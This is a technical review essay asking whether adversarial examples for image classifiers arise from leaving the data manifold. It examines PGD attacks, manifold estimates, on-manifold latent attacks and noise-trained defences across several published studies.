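# Adversarial examples and distance from the data manifold: does manifold flattening explain vulnerability?

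## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and flattening

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had recognised correctly, so that the network labelled each of them an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that after ten years of research on defences, networks are still far easier to fool than human eyes.

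A common explanation of adversarial examples is that natural images occupy only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays. A classifier learns from points on that surface, so a small change that moves an image off it puts the image where training gave the classifier no guidance. A more ambitious version adds that successive layers of the network flatten the surface and separate the classes, and that this makes the network fragile.

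### Measuring a perturbation and finding one

A classifier takes an image as a list of D numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), computes a probability for each class, and predicts the most probable class. D is 784 for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. Each image is a point in D-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. A perturbation δ is the vector from the image x to the altered image x + δ.

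The length of that arrow depends on the norm, the rule for turning D separate changes into one number. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit gives a perturbation with L∞ size 0.1 and L2 size 2.8. Adding 0.1 to the top left pixel alone gives the same L∞ size, but the L2 size drops to 0.1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use a similar contrast to argue that L∞ is an arbitrary proxy for what people notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, make the case for L∞ by noting that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel moves by less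 than that. Neither norm guarantees that the true class stays the same, though a small budget makes it very likely.

An attack is a procedure for finding δ. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation, measured in L2 norm, that would change the label. Most later work instead fixes a budget ε and tests whether any perturbation within it changes the label; on CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in L∞. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% under attack.

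*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for testing models.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives the correct class less probability, and the gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
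3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Then clip the result, so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value or outside the range 0 to 1.
4. Repeat, restart from other random points, and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with y the correct class and Π the clipping operation, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

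The "projected" in PGD refers to the clipping, not to the data manifold. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent setting of 20 steps of size ε/4 with three restarts. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they think PGD comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do. PGD has no information about where natural images lie and can move in any of the D directions, so whether it ends up on or off the data manifold has to be measured.

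### The surface on which images lie

*Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) gives a clear example of such a surface. A 16-by-16 image of a handwritten 9 is a point in 256-dimensional space. The digit can be shifted sideways, shifted up or down, rotated a little, or drawn with a thicker stroke. Varying these four properties continuously produces a family of images that forms a surface of at most four dimensions in that space. A surface like this, which is smooth and looks nearly flat when viewed closely enough, is a manifold.

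The data manifold is far from flat at larger scales. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, point out that when a 3 slides upward, the pixel at the top middle flips between black and white three times, which cannot happen along a straight path through pixel space. Straight-line distance is therefore a poor guide to position on the manifold. In one of their examples, a thick, slanted 9 is closer in pixel distance to a 4 than to another 9, although a rotation and a change of stroke width would turn one 9 into the other.

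The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to natural data in general. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) states it as two assumptions: the examples of each natural class concentrate near a low-dimensional region, and nearly empty space separates the regions of different classes. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each region as a class manifold and defines the data manifold M as their union. This is easy to believe for digits, but nobody can list the parameters along which photographs of cats vary. Even for digits, it is not obvious where a class manifold should stop, since a 6 that keeps rotating eventually becomes a 9.

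At any image on the surface, the tangent directions run along the surface. Rotating the 9 by a tiny angle α changes the image P to roughly P + αT, where the tangent vector T records how fast each pixel changes as the rotation dial turns. Each dial has one such vector. The normal directions are perpendicular to all of them. For example, if no small shift, rotation or thickening puts ink in a blank corner pixel, every tangent vector has a zero in that position, and brightening the pixel moves the image straight off the surface. The codimension is the number of independent normal directions, which is 256 − 4 = 252 for the four-dial digit. It is above 3,000 for CIFAR-10, where Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a class have about 20 dimensions.

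An on-manifold change keeps the input on M, and an off-manifold change takes it away. The distance from the manifold is the distance to the nearest point of M,

$$d(x, M) = \min_{m \in M} \lVert x - m \rVert,$$

and that nearest point is the projection of x. Close to an image the surface is almost flat, so a small perturbation splits into a tangent part, which slides the image along M, and a normal part, whose L2 length is the distance from M. If the distance from M equals the full length of the perturbation, the image has left at a right angle.

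Any perturbation chosen without regard to the surface will leave it almost perpendicularly, because nearly all directions are normal to it. For a random perturbation in D dimensions, the share of squared length that lies along a k-dimensional surface is k/D on average, which is 4/256 or about 1.6% for the digit and well under 1% for CIFAR-10. A measured right angle is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples are special unless it is compared with the angle for noise.

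Khoury and Hadfield-Menell draw a different conclusion from codimension. To resist every perturbation of size up to ε, a classifier must be correct at every point within ε of the surface M. These points form a tube that has all 256 dimensions, even if M has only four, and the training data come only from M.

### From rare pockets to the manifold

According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Szegedy's group and one led by Battista Biggio independently demonstrated the fragility of neural networks in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in pockets of extremely low probability, which are too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. They blamed the high non-linearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow and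 colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. If each of n pixels moves by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the effects add up to εmn, which becomes large when n is large. Tanay and Griffin objected that the unperturbed signal also grows with n, and they found that enlarging MNIST digits from 28-by-28 to 200-by-200 made the problem no worse. They proposed instead that a boundary can separate the classes well on the data manifold but extend beyond it at a tilt, so that it lies close to the data throughout. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele called it a widely accepted theory that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but complained that hardly anyone had tested it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists this theory alongside linearity, boundary geometry and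 several other explanations.

### What a hidden layer does to the surface

A hidden layer multiplies every point that reaches it by the same matrix of weights W, adds the same vector of biases b, and passes each coordinate through a fixed non-linear function φ, mapping x to φ(Wx + b). The matrix rotates, stretches and squashes the whole set of points, and may change the number of dimensions. The biases shift the set, and the non-linearity bends it. ReLU, the common choice, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, which puts creases in a smooth surface. The data manifold therefore has an image in each layer, where tangent directions, normal directions and distances are defined as they are in pixel space, although the units differ from layer to layer.

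*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how simple curves change as they pass through networks with random weights. When the weights are small, nearby points move closer together from layer to layer. When the weights are large enough, nearby points separate, and the curvature of the functions the network computes grows exponentially with depth. Depth can therefore bend a surface severely even without training, but the result doesn't show what a network does once it has learned to classify.

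Flattening is a reduction in the curvature of the data manifold from one layer to the next, so that straight-line distances approach distances along the surface. Bengio and colleagues looked for it by averaging examples, since the midpoint between two examples on a flat manifold is also on the manifold. They averaged two photographs of faces pixel by pixel and got a face with two overlapping mouths. When they averaged the same two faces in the second hidden layer of a network and converted the result back into an image, the face had one mouth. Their networks learned to model images rather than classify them, so this result too is suggestive at best about classifiers.

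Untangling rearranges class manifolds so that they are easier to separate with a flat boundary. The idea came into machine learning from neuroscience. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* recounts how DiCarlo and Cox used it to describe how the visual system recognises an object across changes of pose, position and size. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) relates the geometry of such manifolds to classification capacity, a measure of how well a layer supports telling objects apart.

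Flattening a data manifold and untangling its classes are different things, though the two terms often appear together. Suppose a flat sheet of paper has three parallel stripes, red, blue and red, with each color representing a class. No single straight cut can separate the red from the blue. If the sheet is bent into a trough with the blue stripe at the bottom, a horizontal plane just above the blue separates the classes completely. The bend untangles the classes by adding curvature, and flattening the sheet would tangle them again. Trained classifiers may well do something similar, since *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) reports highly curved data manifolds at the output layer in every network it covers.

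### Four claims

Someone who blames adversarial examples on the manifold may mean any of the following.

1. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
2. They fool the classifier because they lie off it.
3. Trained networks flatten class manifolds from layer to layer.
4. That flattening makes the networks fragile.

Each of these claims can be true without the next. Even if all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, that may not be why they work, because random noise also moves inputs off the manifold and is mostly harmless. In an MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified every training digit after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, but none after larger random noise of size 0.1. An explanation based on the manifold has to account for why a few directions normal to the manifold are so dangerous when the rest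 are harmless. It also has to account for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, which Stutz and colleagues constructed.

Even if adversarial examples work because they leave the data manifold, flattening need not be involved. A linear classifier has no hidden layers that could flatten the manifold, yet Tanay and Griffin show that its boundary can tilt until it lies arbitrarily close to the data, with no loss of accuracy, as long as the data barely vary in some direction.

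Flattening describes what happens to points on the data manifold, but fragility depends on points beside it. An argument from one to the other therefore needs a separate reason why layers that flatten the manifold should also stretch the normal directions, or bring the decision boundary closer along them. For example, suppose the manifold is a curved line in the plane, and a layer straightens it and multiplies each nearby point's distance from it by some factor c. The line comes out equally straight whatever c is, but the layer shrinks an off-manifold perturbation to a hundredth of its size if c = 0.01 and magnifies it a hundredfold if c = 100.

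## How far adversarial images lie from the manifold

The data manifold M for photographs isn't known exactly, so every measurement of the distance from an attacked image x̃ to M relies on an estimate of M. These estimates differ a lot, which explains much of the disagreement about whether adversarial examples lie on or off the manifold.

### Estimating the distance in pixel space

The easiest case is a dataset that the researchers generated themselves. Stutz and colleagues built one called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. A program, the decoder, takes a letter, a font and six numbers (two for translation, two for shear, one for scale, one for rotation) and draws a 28-by-28 image. These inputs form the latent code z, and dec(z) is the resulting image. To project x̃ onto the manifold, they held the letter and font fixed and adjusted the six numbers by gradient descent to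 find

$$\tilde z = \arg\min_z \lVert \mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde x \rVert_2 .$$

The projection is dec(z̃), and the distance from the image to this projection is taken as its distance from the manifold. The search ran for 100 steps, and more did not help. It may stop at a local minimum, and another font might contain a closer image, so the method can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. The method's main limitation is that it needs the program that generated the data, and photographs have no such program.

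When only samples from the manifold are available, an image's neighbours can be used to approximate it. For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial example and subtracted the original image x from each. The 50 differences span a flat surface through x. They then used least squares to find the combination of differences closest to the perturbation δ. The length of the remainder is the adversarial example's distance from the flat surface.

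This sheet has 50 dimensions whether the true surface has five or 500. If the surface curves, a straight line from x to a neighbour also leaves the surface. And because the sheet passes through x, the original image has a distance of zero by construction. Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a sheet through the neighbours' mean, and the distances of attacked images still differed from those of untouched test images. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses a more recent variant without a sharp cut-off between on-manifold and off-manifold. It computes how much the neighbours vary in each direction and treats directions with almost no variation as off-manifold. A direction in which a few neighbours vary little by chance would also count as off-manifold.

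The remaining option is to learn the surface with an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses an image into k numbers with a decoder network that turns them back into an image. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* finds the tangent directions by nudging each of the k numbers and recording how the decoded image changes. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) takes them from the ready-made autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion.

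The choice of k is awkward. As Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out, the best generators of this type need nearly as many latent numbers as the image has pixels, and when k equals D every direction counts as tangent. A small k gives poor copies. In the dimpled-manifold experiments, the average L2 distance between an image and its copy was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The adversarial perturbations had average lengths of only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. The tangent directions therefore belong to a point much farther from the image than the adversarial example is. (The mean squared errors listed in the same paper imply smaller gaps, of roughly 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even these exceed the perturbation.)

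Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce far better images but are no better at projecting onto M. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, added noise to attacked CIFAR-10 images and used a diffusion model to remove it. The average L2 distance to the clean original rose from 1.077 to 3.641. A true projection could at most double the distance, to 2.154. The clean image is on M, so the nearest point of M is no farther from the attacked image than the clean image is. A version of the model with no randomness also exceeded this limit, at 2.810, and the process moved images with uniform noise farther from their originals too.

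### Adversarial examples leave at a right angle

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on four datasets: FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the network had to label male or female). They used training sets of 250 to 40,000 images and trained five networks for each size. They then ran a gradient attack like PGD on 1,000 test images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and stopping as soon as the network's label changed.

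For the 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS, the projection was almost always the original test image. The distance from the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the length of the perturbation,

$$\lVert \tilde x - \pi(\tilde x) \rVert_2 \approx \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert_2 = \lVert \delta \rVert_2 ,$$

where π(x̃) is the projection. The images had left the manifold at almost a right angle. The 3,837 adversarial examples on EMNIST gave the same result with the neighbour method, and a different attack, which looks for perturbations of small L2 length, also took images off the manifold.

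Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero at natural images. If the loss were exactly constant along M, its gradient would have no tangent component and would have to be perpendicular to M. But a loss can be tiny everywhere on M and still vary along it, and the direction of the gradient depends on that variation, however small. Bordt and colleagues prove that the effect can be large by constructing a two-class problem in which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient lies within the tangent directions at nearly half of the points and is perpendicular to them at nearly half.

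### Random noise does the same

High codimension alone produces angles like these. If a class of CIFAR-10 images has 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, random noise has on average about 99.3% of its squared length in normal directions, so its distance from the manifold is 99.7% of its length. On FONTS, with letter and font fixed, the surface has six dimensions out of 784, and the distance is 99.6% of the noise's length. For the 50-dimensional sheet for EMNIST, it is still about 97%. If Stutz and colleagues had projected a noisy letter onto the manifold, they would have got back almost exactly the original letter. Their measurement is good evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but it does not distinguish them from noise.

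An experiment by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell shows that codimension affects how to interpret the angle between a perturbation and the manifold's normal directions. They attacked networks trained on points from circles in spaces of increasing dimension. In codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal direction, far more than the 11% expected for random directions in a plane. In codimension 500, nearly all the perturbations were within 20 degrees of the normal directions, but random directions are typically within 3 degrees and almost never beyond 20, so this result is not evidence that attacks favor the normal directions.

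A fair test compares the tangent part of an adversarial perturbation with the tangent part of noise of the same length. The dimpled-manifold paper reports this comparison for digits and for two classes each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ratio in the table is the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its tangent part, so a higher ratio means the perturbation points more directly away from the manifold.

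| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel dimensions D | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions k of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Ratio for random noise, √(D/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Ratio for adversarial perturbations | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Length of attacks restricted to tangent directions, relative to unrestricted ones | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations leave the manifold at a slightly steeper angle than noise does. On ImageNet the angle is slightly shallower than for noise, and on MNIST the component tangent to the manifold is nearly twice as long as that of noise.

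The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which each PGD step moved only in the estimated tangent directions. On-manifold errors were four to six times as far away as ordinary adversarial examples, but restricting the attack to fewer directions could explain much of that gap, so it doesn't prove that the manifold is comparatively safe. If the classifier is close to linear over such short distances, confining an attack to any k random directions would lengthen it by a factor of about √(D/k), because the restriction shrinks the usable gradient by that factor. On CIFAR-10 this predicts a factor of 4.9, compared with the measured 6.2. On MNIST and ImageNet, the tangent directions are more dangerous than random ones.

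The paper also reports that the tangent part of a perturbation, applied alone, produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the full change in the class scores on the three datasets. In a linear classifier, the tangent part's share of the change would equal its share of the perturbation's squared length, which is about 7%, 3% and 3%. So this result, too, is roughly what the angle already implies.

Bordt and colleagues made the comparison more cleanly by using an autoencoder to generate new digits, which therefore lay on a known 10-dimensional surface in 1,024 dimensions, and training a classifier on them. A random vector has about 0.1 of its length in the tangent directions of this surface, while the gradient of the classifier's score had 0.31. The gradient's tangent part was larger than the random baseline on all six of their datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10, where it averaged 0.27 for the images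 in their user study, against a baseline of 0.22 (k = 144). An L2 attack begins by moving along such a gradient, so it should leave the manifold a little less steeply than noise does. Still, a tangent part of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the squared length in normal directions.

During training, the gradient's alignment started at the random level, rose quickly, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, prevented that fall and brought the tangent part to 0.68.

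*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in the hidden representations of models that link images to text, where attacked images lie more in directions that clean images rarely occupy.

### Looking for errors on the manifold

Even if attacks usually leave the manifold, they may not need to. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) turns this into a test: if leaving the manifold is what causes the errors, errors on it should be hard to find. Stutz and colleagues looked for them by attacking the latent code instead of the pixels. They encoded an image as z = enc(x) and searched for a small change ζ to the code that would mislead the classifier f:

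$$\max_\zeta \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta .$$

The procedure is the same as PGD, except that the gradient is backpropagated through the decoder as well as the classifier. The decoder generates the image from whatever ζ the search finds, so the image stays on the surface defined by the decoder. They set η to 0.3. For FONTS, they had the true decoder. For the other datasets, they trained a separate decoder for each class, using an autoencoder combined with a second network trained to distinguish its output from real images.

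A small change to the code can still change what the picture shows. If a 5 slides along the manifold until it is a 6, a classifier that labels it 6 has made no mistake. Stutz and colleagues therefore call x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for every other class } y' ,$$

where p is the true distribution of the data. The classifier must be wrong while the original class remains the most probable one. Nobody knows p for handwriting, which is why they trained one decoder per class: a decoder that has seen only fives should draw only fives. When they tried a single decoder for all classes, some of the images changed class even with η cut to 0.1.

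The latent attack found errors on all four datasets, though Stutz and colleagues describe them as significantly harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. Ordinary perturbations resemble random noise, while the latent attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA the decoder was too weak to draw convincing faces, so it's doubtful that those images were on the manifold.

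These errors behaved like ordinary test errors. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the networks made fewer mistakes on the test set, and the latent attack succeeded less often on the images they classified correctly. Test error and the latent attack's success rate were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed, and for networks without convolutional layers it stayed near 100% regardless of test error.

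Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold "is essentially generalization". Part of this is true by definition, since any misclassified image on a class manifold could have appeared in a larger test set. The correlation between the two is still informative, because test error is an average over images, whereas the attack searches for the worst image nearby. A classifier with very few errors overall could in principle have one close to every test image.

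### Strong on-manifold attacks on photographs

The results so far suggest that on-manifold errors are uncommon and that more data reduces them. But Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report on-manifold attacks that do more damage than off-manifold ones. They used two estimates of the manifold.

The first attack works in latent space, much like that of Stutz and colleagues. The decoder had 10 latent dimensions for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the decoder was StyleGAN, a stronger image generator. The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard and adversarial training.

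| Dataset | Training | Clean images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

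For networks with standard training, the latent attack is stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. The two attacks differ most on adversarially trained networks, which resist small pixel changes but lose accuracy sharply under latent ones.

It is hard to say how much of that collapse has to do with the manifold. The latent attack has no limit on how far it can move an image in pixel space, so its results aren't directly comparable with PGD's. Xiao and colleagues also say that their CIFAR-10 decoder was not good enough and that small changes to the latent code gave blurred images. Blur takes a photograph off the manifold, so a blurred photograph that fools a network is not an on-manifold error. The accuracy tables leave out the natural control, which is accuracy on images passed through the encoder and decoder without an attack.

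The results of training on latent attacks also seem to depend on how well the generator fits the data. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks this way, the networks classified 96.78% of attacked images correctly on MNIST but only 26.66% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer showed their class clearly. The training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%, but raised it on ImageNet, where the generator was better, from 74.72% to 78.10%. Stutz and colleagues found that training on latent attacks improved accuracy markedly on FONTS, less on EMNIST, and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where their decoders fit the data less well.

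Xiao and colleagues' second attack avoids the problem of unequal size. For each class, they computed the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. They then restricted a PGD attack of fixed L2 length to the directions with the most variation, which they treated as on-manifold, or to those with the least. On CIFAR-10, attacking in the top 500 directions reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500 directions and 5.27% for all 3,072. The top-500 and bottom-500 attacks have the same length and number of directions, so this comes close to the comparison that the right-angle measurements lack.

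However, it compares directions of high and low variance, and 500 directions is far more than the perhaps 20 dimensions of the surface itself. A curved surface with only a few dimensions can extend along hundreds of principal directions, and most points in the flat space that contains it are far from the surface. For example, a smooth wash of colour across a photograph could lie almost entirely in the top directions without making the picture look any more natural.

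The corresponding result for adversarially trained networks is unclear. Xiao and colleagues report 58.74% accuracy under attacks restricted to the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% under attacks restricted to the top 1,000, which contradicts their conclusion that the top directions are more dangerous. They also report 73.22% accuracy under an unrestricted attack on the same network, although with an equal budget an unrestricted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a restricted one.

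*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that the top principal components contribute very little to unrestricted attacks, and that the middle components individually contribute the most. This may be compatible with the 12% figure, because a block of 500 components probably reaches well into the middle range.

Xiao and colleagues' own theory also has unrestricted attacks leaving the manifold. They model the data as a Gaussian cloud with variance λᵢ along principal direction i. The worst perturbation then takes the image's displacement from the mean along each direction and multiplies it by

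$$\frac{1}{L\lambda_i - 1},$$

where L is a constant that gets smaller as the budget grows. If L is 200, the factor is about 0.005 for a direction with variance 1, and 1 for a direction with variance 0.01. Nearly all the movement is in directions where the data barely vary. This is weaker support than it looks, because the loss in the model is the improbability of the image under the cloud. An attack that raises this loss moves away from the data almost by definition.

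The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Stutz and colleagues measured where an unrestricted attack ends up, Xiao and colleagues measured how much damage a restricted one can do, and both found errors that lie on the manifold as they estimated it. Such errors appear more common when the estimate is looser. If it includes blurred faces or 500 principal directions, ordinary off-manifold perturbations are counted as on-manifold. An estimate can also be too tight. Ten latent variables won't capture every habit of handwriting, so a stroke that some people make would count as a departure from the manifold.

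## Errors on the manifold when the manifold is known exactly

Generated data such as FONTS remove the need to estimate M, but the FONTS program takes the letter as an input. It can't turn an A gradually into a B, so the true boundary between two letters doesn't lie on M. This makes it hard to tell whether a misclassified image was a difficult case or an easy one. Measuring difficulty requires a program that can also compute the correct label of any image it draws.

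### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats built a dataset of this kind, called Squiggles, for *When adversarial examples are excusable*. A program draws a curve in each image, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

1. Draw a random latent code z. In the main version of the dataset, z consists of 1,200 numbers, which set the strengths, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves. The sum of the waves gives the position of an imaginary pen at each moment.
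2. Compute 100 points along the pen's path.
3. Join the points with straight segments and check whether any two segments cross. This gives the label.
4. Paint a 60-by-60 greyscale image in which a pixel is brighter the closer it is to one of the 100 points.

The image depends only on the two coordinates of each of the 100 points, so the data manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space. Every step except the labelling is differentiable, which makes latent attacks possible, and the program can recompute the true label after every change. A loop in a curve can shrink until it disappears, so the true border between the classes runs through the manifold, unlike in FONTS.

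Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on 66 million curves, using each curve only once. It classified 98.75% of 98,304 test curves correctly, while always answering "no crossing" would score 65.2%. The same network was less accurate when trained on fewer curves, reaching only 89.35% with about 33,000 and 97.95% with about two million, which is more examples than ImageNet has.

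To find out how hard each curve was to classify, they measured how far its latent code had to move before the true label changed. They ran PGD on the code with nine budgets, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8 in L2 norm, and recorded the smallest budget at which a crossing really appeared or vanished. The gradients came from a second network, trained on a different family of curves to make the measurement less likely to share the blind spots of the network under study. This method can overestimate the distance to the true border but not underestimate it. About 6% of all test curves were within 0.01875 of the border, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong. Most of its ordinary mistakes were therefore on borderline curves, such as those with a tiny loop or two strands that almost touch.

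Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in latent space, as Stutz and colleagues had done. The most effective attack, with a budget of 0.075, lowered accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. The curves that fooled the network were closer to the true border than typical curves, but not as close as the ones it misclassified without an attack.

An attack on the pixels was far more damaging, lowering accuracy to 12.86% with an L2 budget of 0.15. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, that budget changes each pixel by 0.0025, less than 1/255. The pixel attack also succeeded on both easy and hard curves, so a network that detects small loops nearly every time could fail on a curve with one enormous loop.

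The two budgets are in different units, so 0.075 in latent space isn't simply half of 0.15 in pixel space. It is fairer to compare the pixel result with the worst result at any latent budget, and larger latent budgets reduced accuracy less than 0.075 did. They often moved a curve across the true border, where the network's new answer was correct, and sometimes made the curve easier to classify. But an attack that crosses the border may skip errors on the near side, so a search that kept the true label fixed might push accuracy below 94.8%. It would still have to find far more errors to approach 12.86%.

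These results are the clearest support so far for the view that leaving the manifold causes the errors, because the manifold and the labels are known exactly and the network had enough data to learn the manifold well.

### Inflating the manifold with noise

If a network fails off the manifold because it never trained there, training on images from the surrounding space should help. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which they describe as inflating the manifold "like a balloon". The noise has an average length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, much larger than the perturbation's length of 0.15. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Errors under attack thus fell by 92%, and Kindermans and Staats attribute that share of the successful attacks to leaving the manifold. The remaining errors were about as close to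 the true border as ordinary test mistakes, which is why they call these errors "excusable" in their title.

The balloon picture is slightly misleading because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in 3,600 dimensions, so nearly all noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell about 4.8 away from it. The attack operates within 0.15 of the clean curve, where training images almost never fall. The noise must therefore protect the network in some less direct way than by supplying examples of attacked images.

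Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a formula that suggests how. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and noise with standard deviation σ carries the image across it with probability μ. Then the distance from the image to the boundary is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. With σ = 0.08, an image is safe from every perturbation of length 0.15 if the network misclassifies fewer than 3% of its noisy copies. Training on noise pushes that percentage down, which moves the boundary away from the image. Nothing in this argument mentions a manifold. The recovery to 92.84% is what the off-manifold account predicts, but anyone who thinks that the boundary is simply too close to the data would predict it too.

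Kindermans and Staats also split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The attacks looked meaningful because they concentrated on the parts of the curve that mattered for the label, but most of their power came from the off-manifold part. Training on noise made the network much harder to fool, but the off-manifold directions were still harmful. As with the right-angle measurements, it is unclear how much we can learn about the manifold from this result, because at least 3,400 of the 3,600 directions are normal to it.

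They repeated the experiment with images of 120 by 120 pixels. The curves still have 100 points, so the manifold still has at most 200 dimensions, but the space around it now has 14,400. The accuracy of a network trained without noise rose to 99.59% on clean images and to 98.62% under the strongest latent attack, presumably because small loops are easier to see in a larger picture, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Changing only the resolution therefore increased on-manifold robustness and reduced off-manifold robustness, which is hard to explain if they are the same property.

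Noise helped again at the higher resolution, where accuracy was 96.50% under an attack of length 0.15. But a picture with four times as many pixels needs an attack twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount, and at length 0.30 accuracy fell to 88.52%. Longer attacks are harder to defend against. By Ford and colleagues' formula, if the noise stays at 0.08, moving a flat boundary from 0.15 to 0.30 away requires cutting the error rate in noise from 3% to about 0.009%. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the defence to scale indefinitely.

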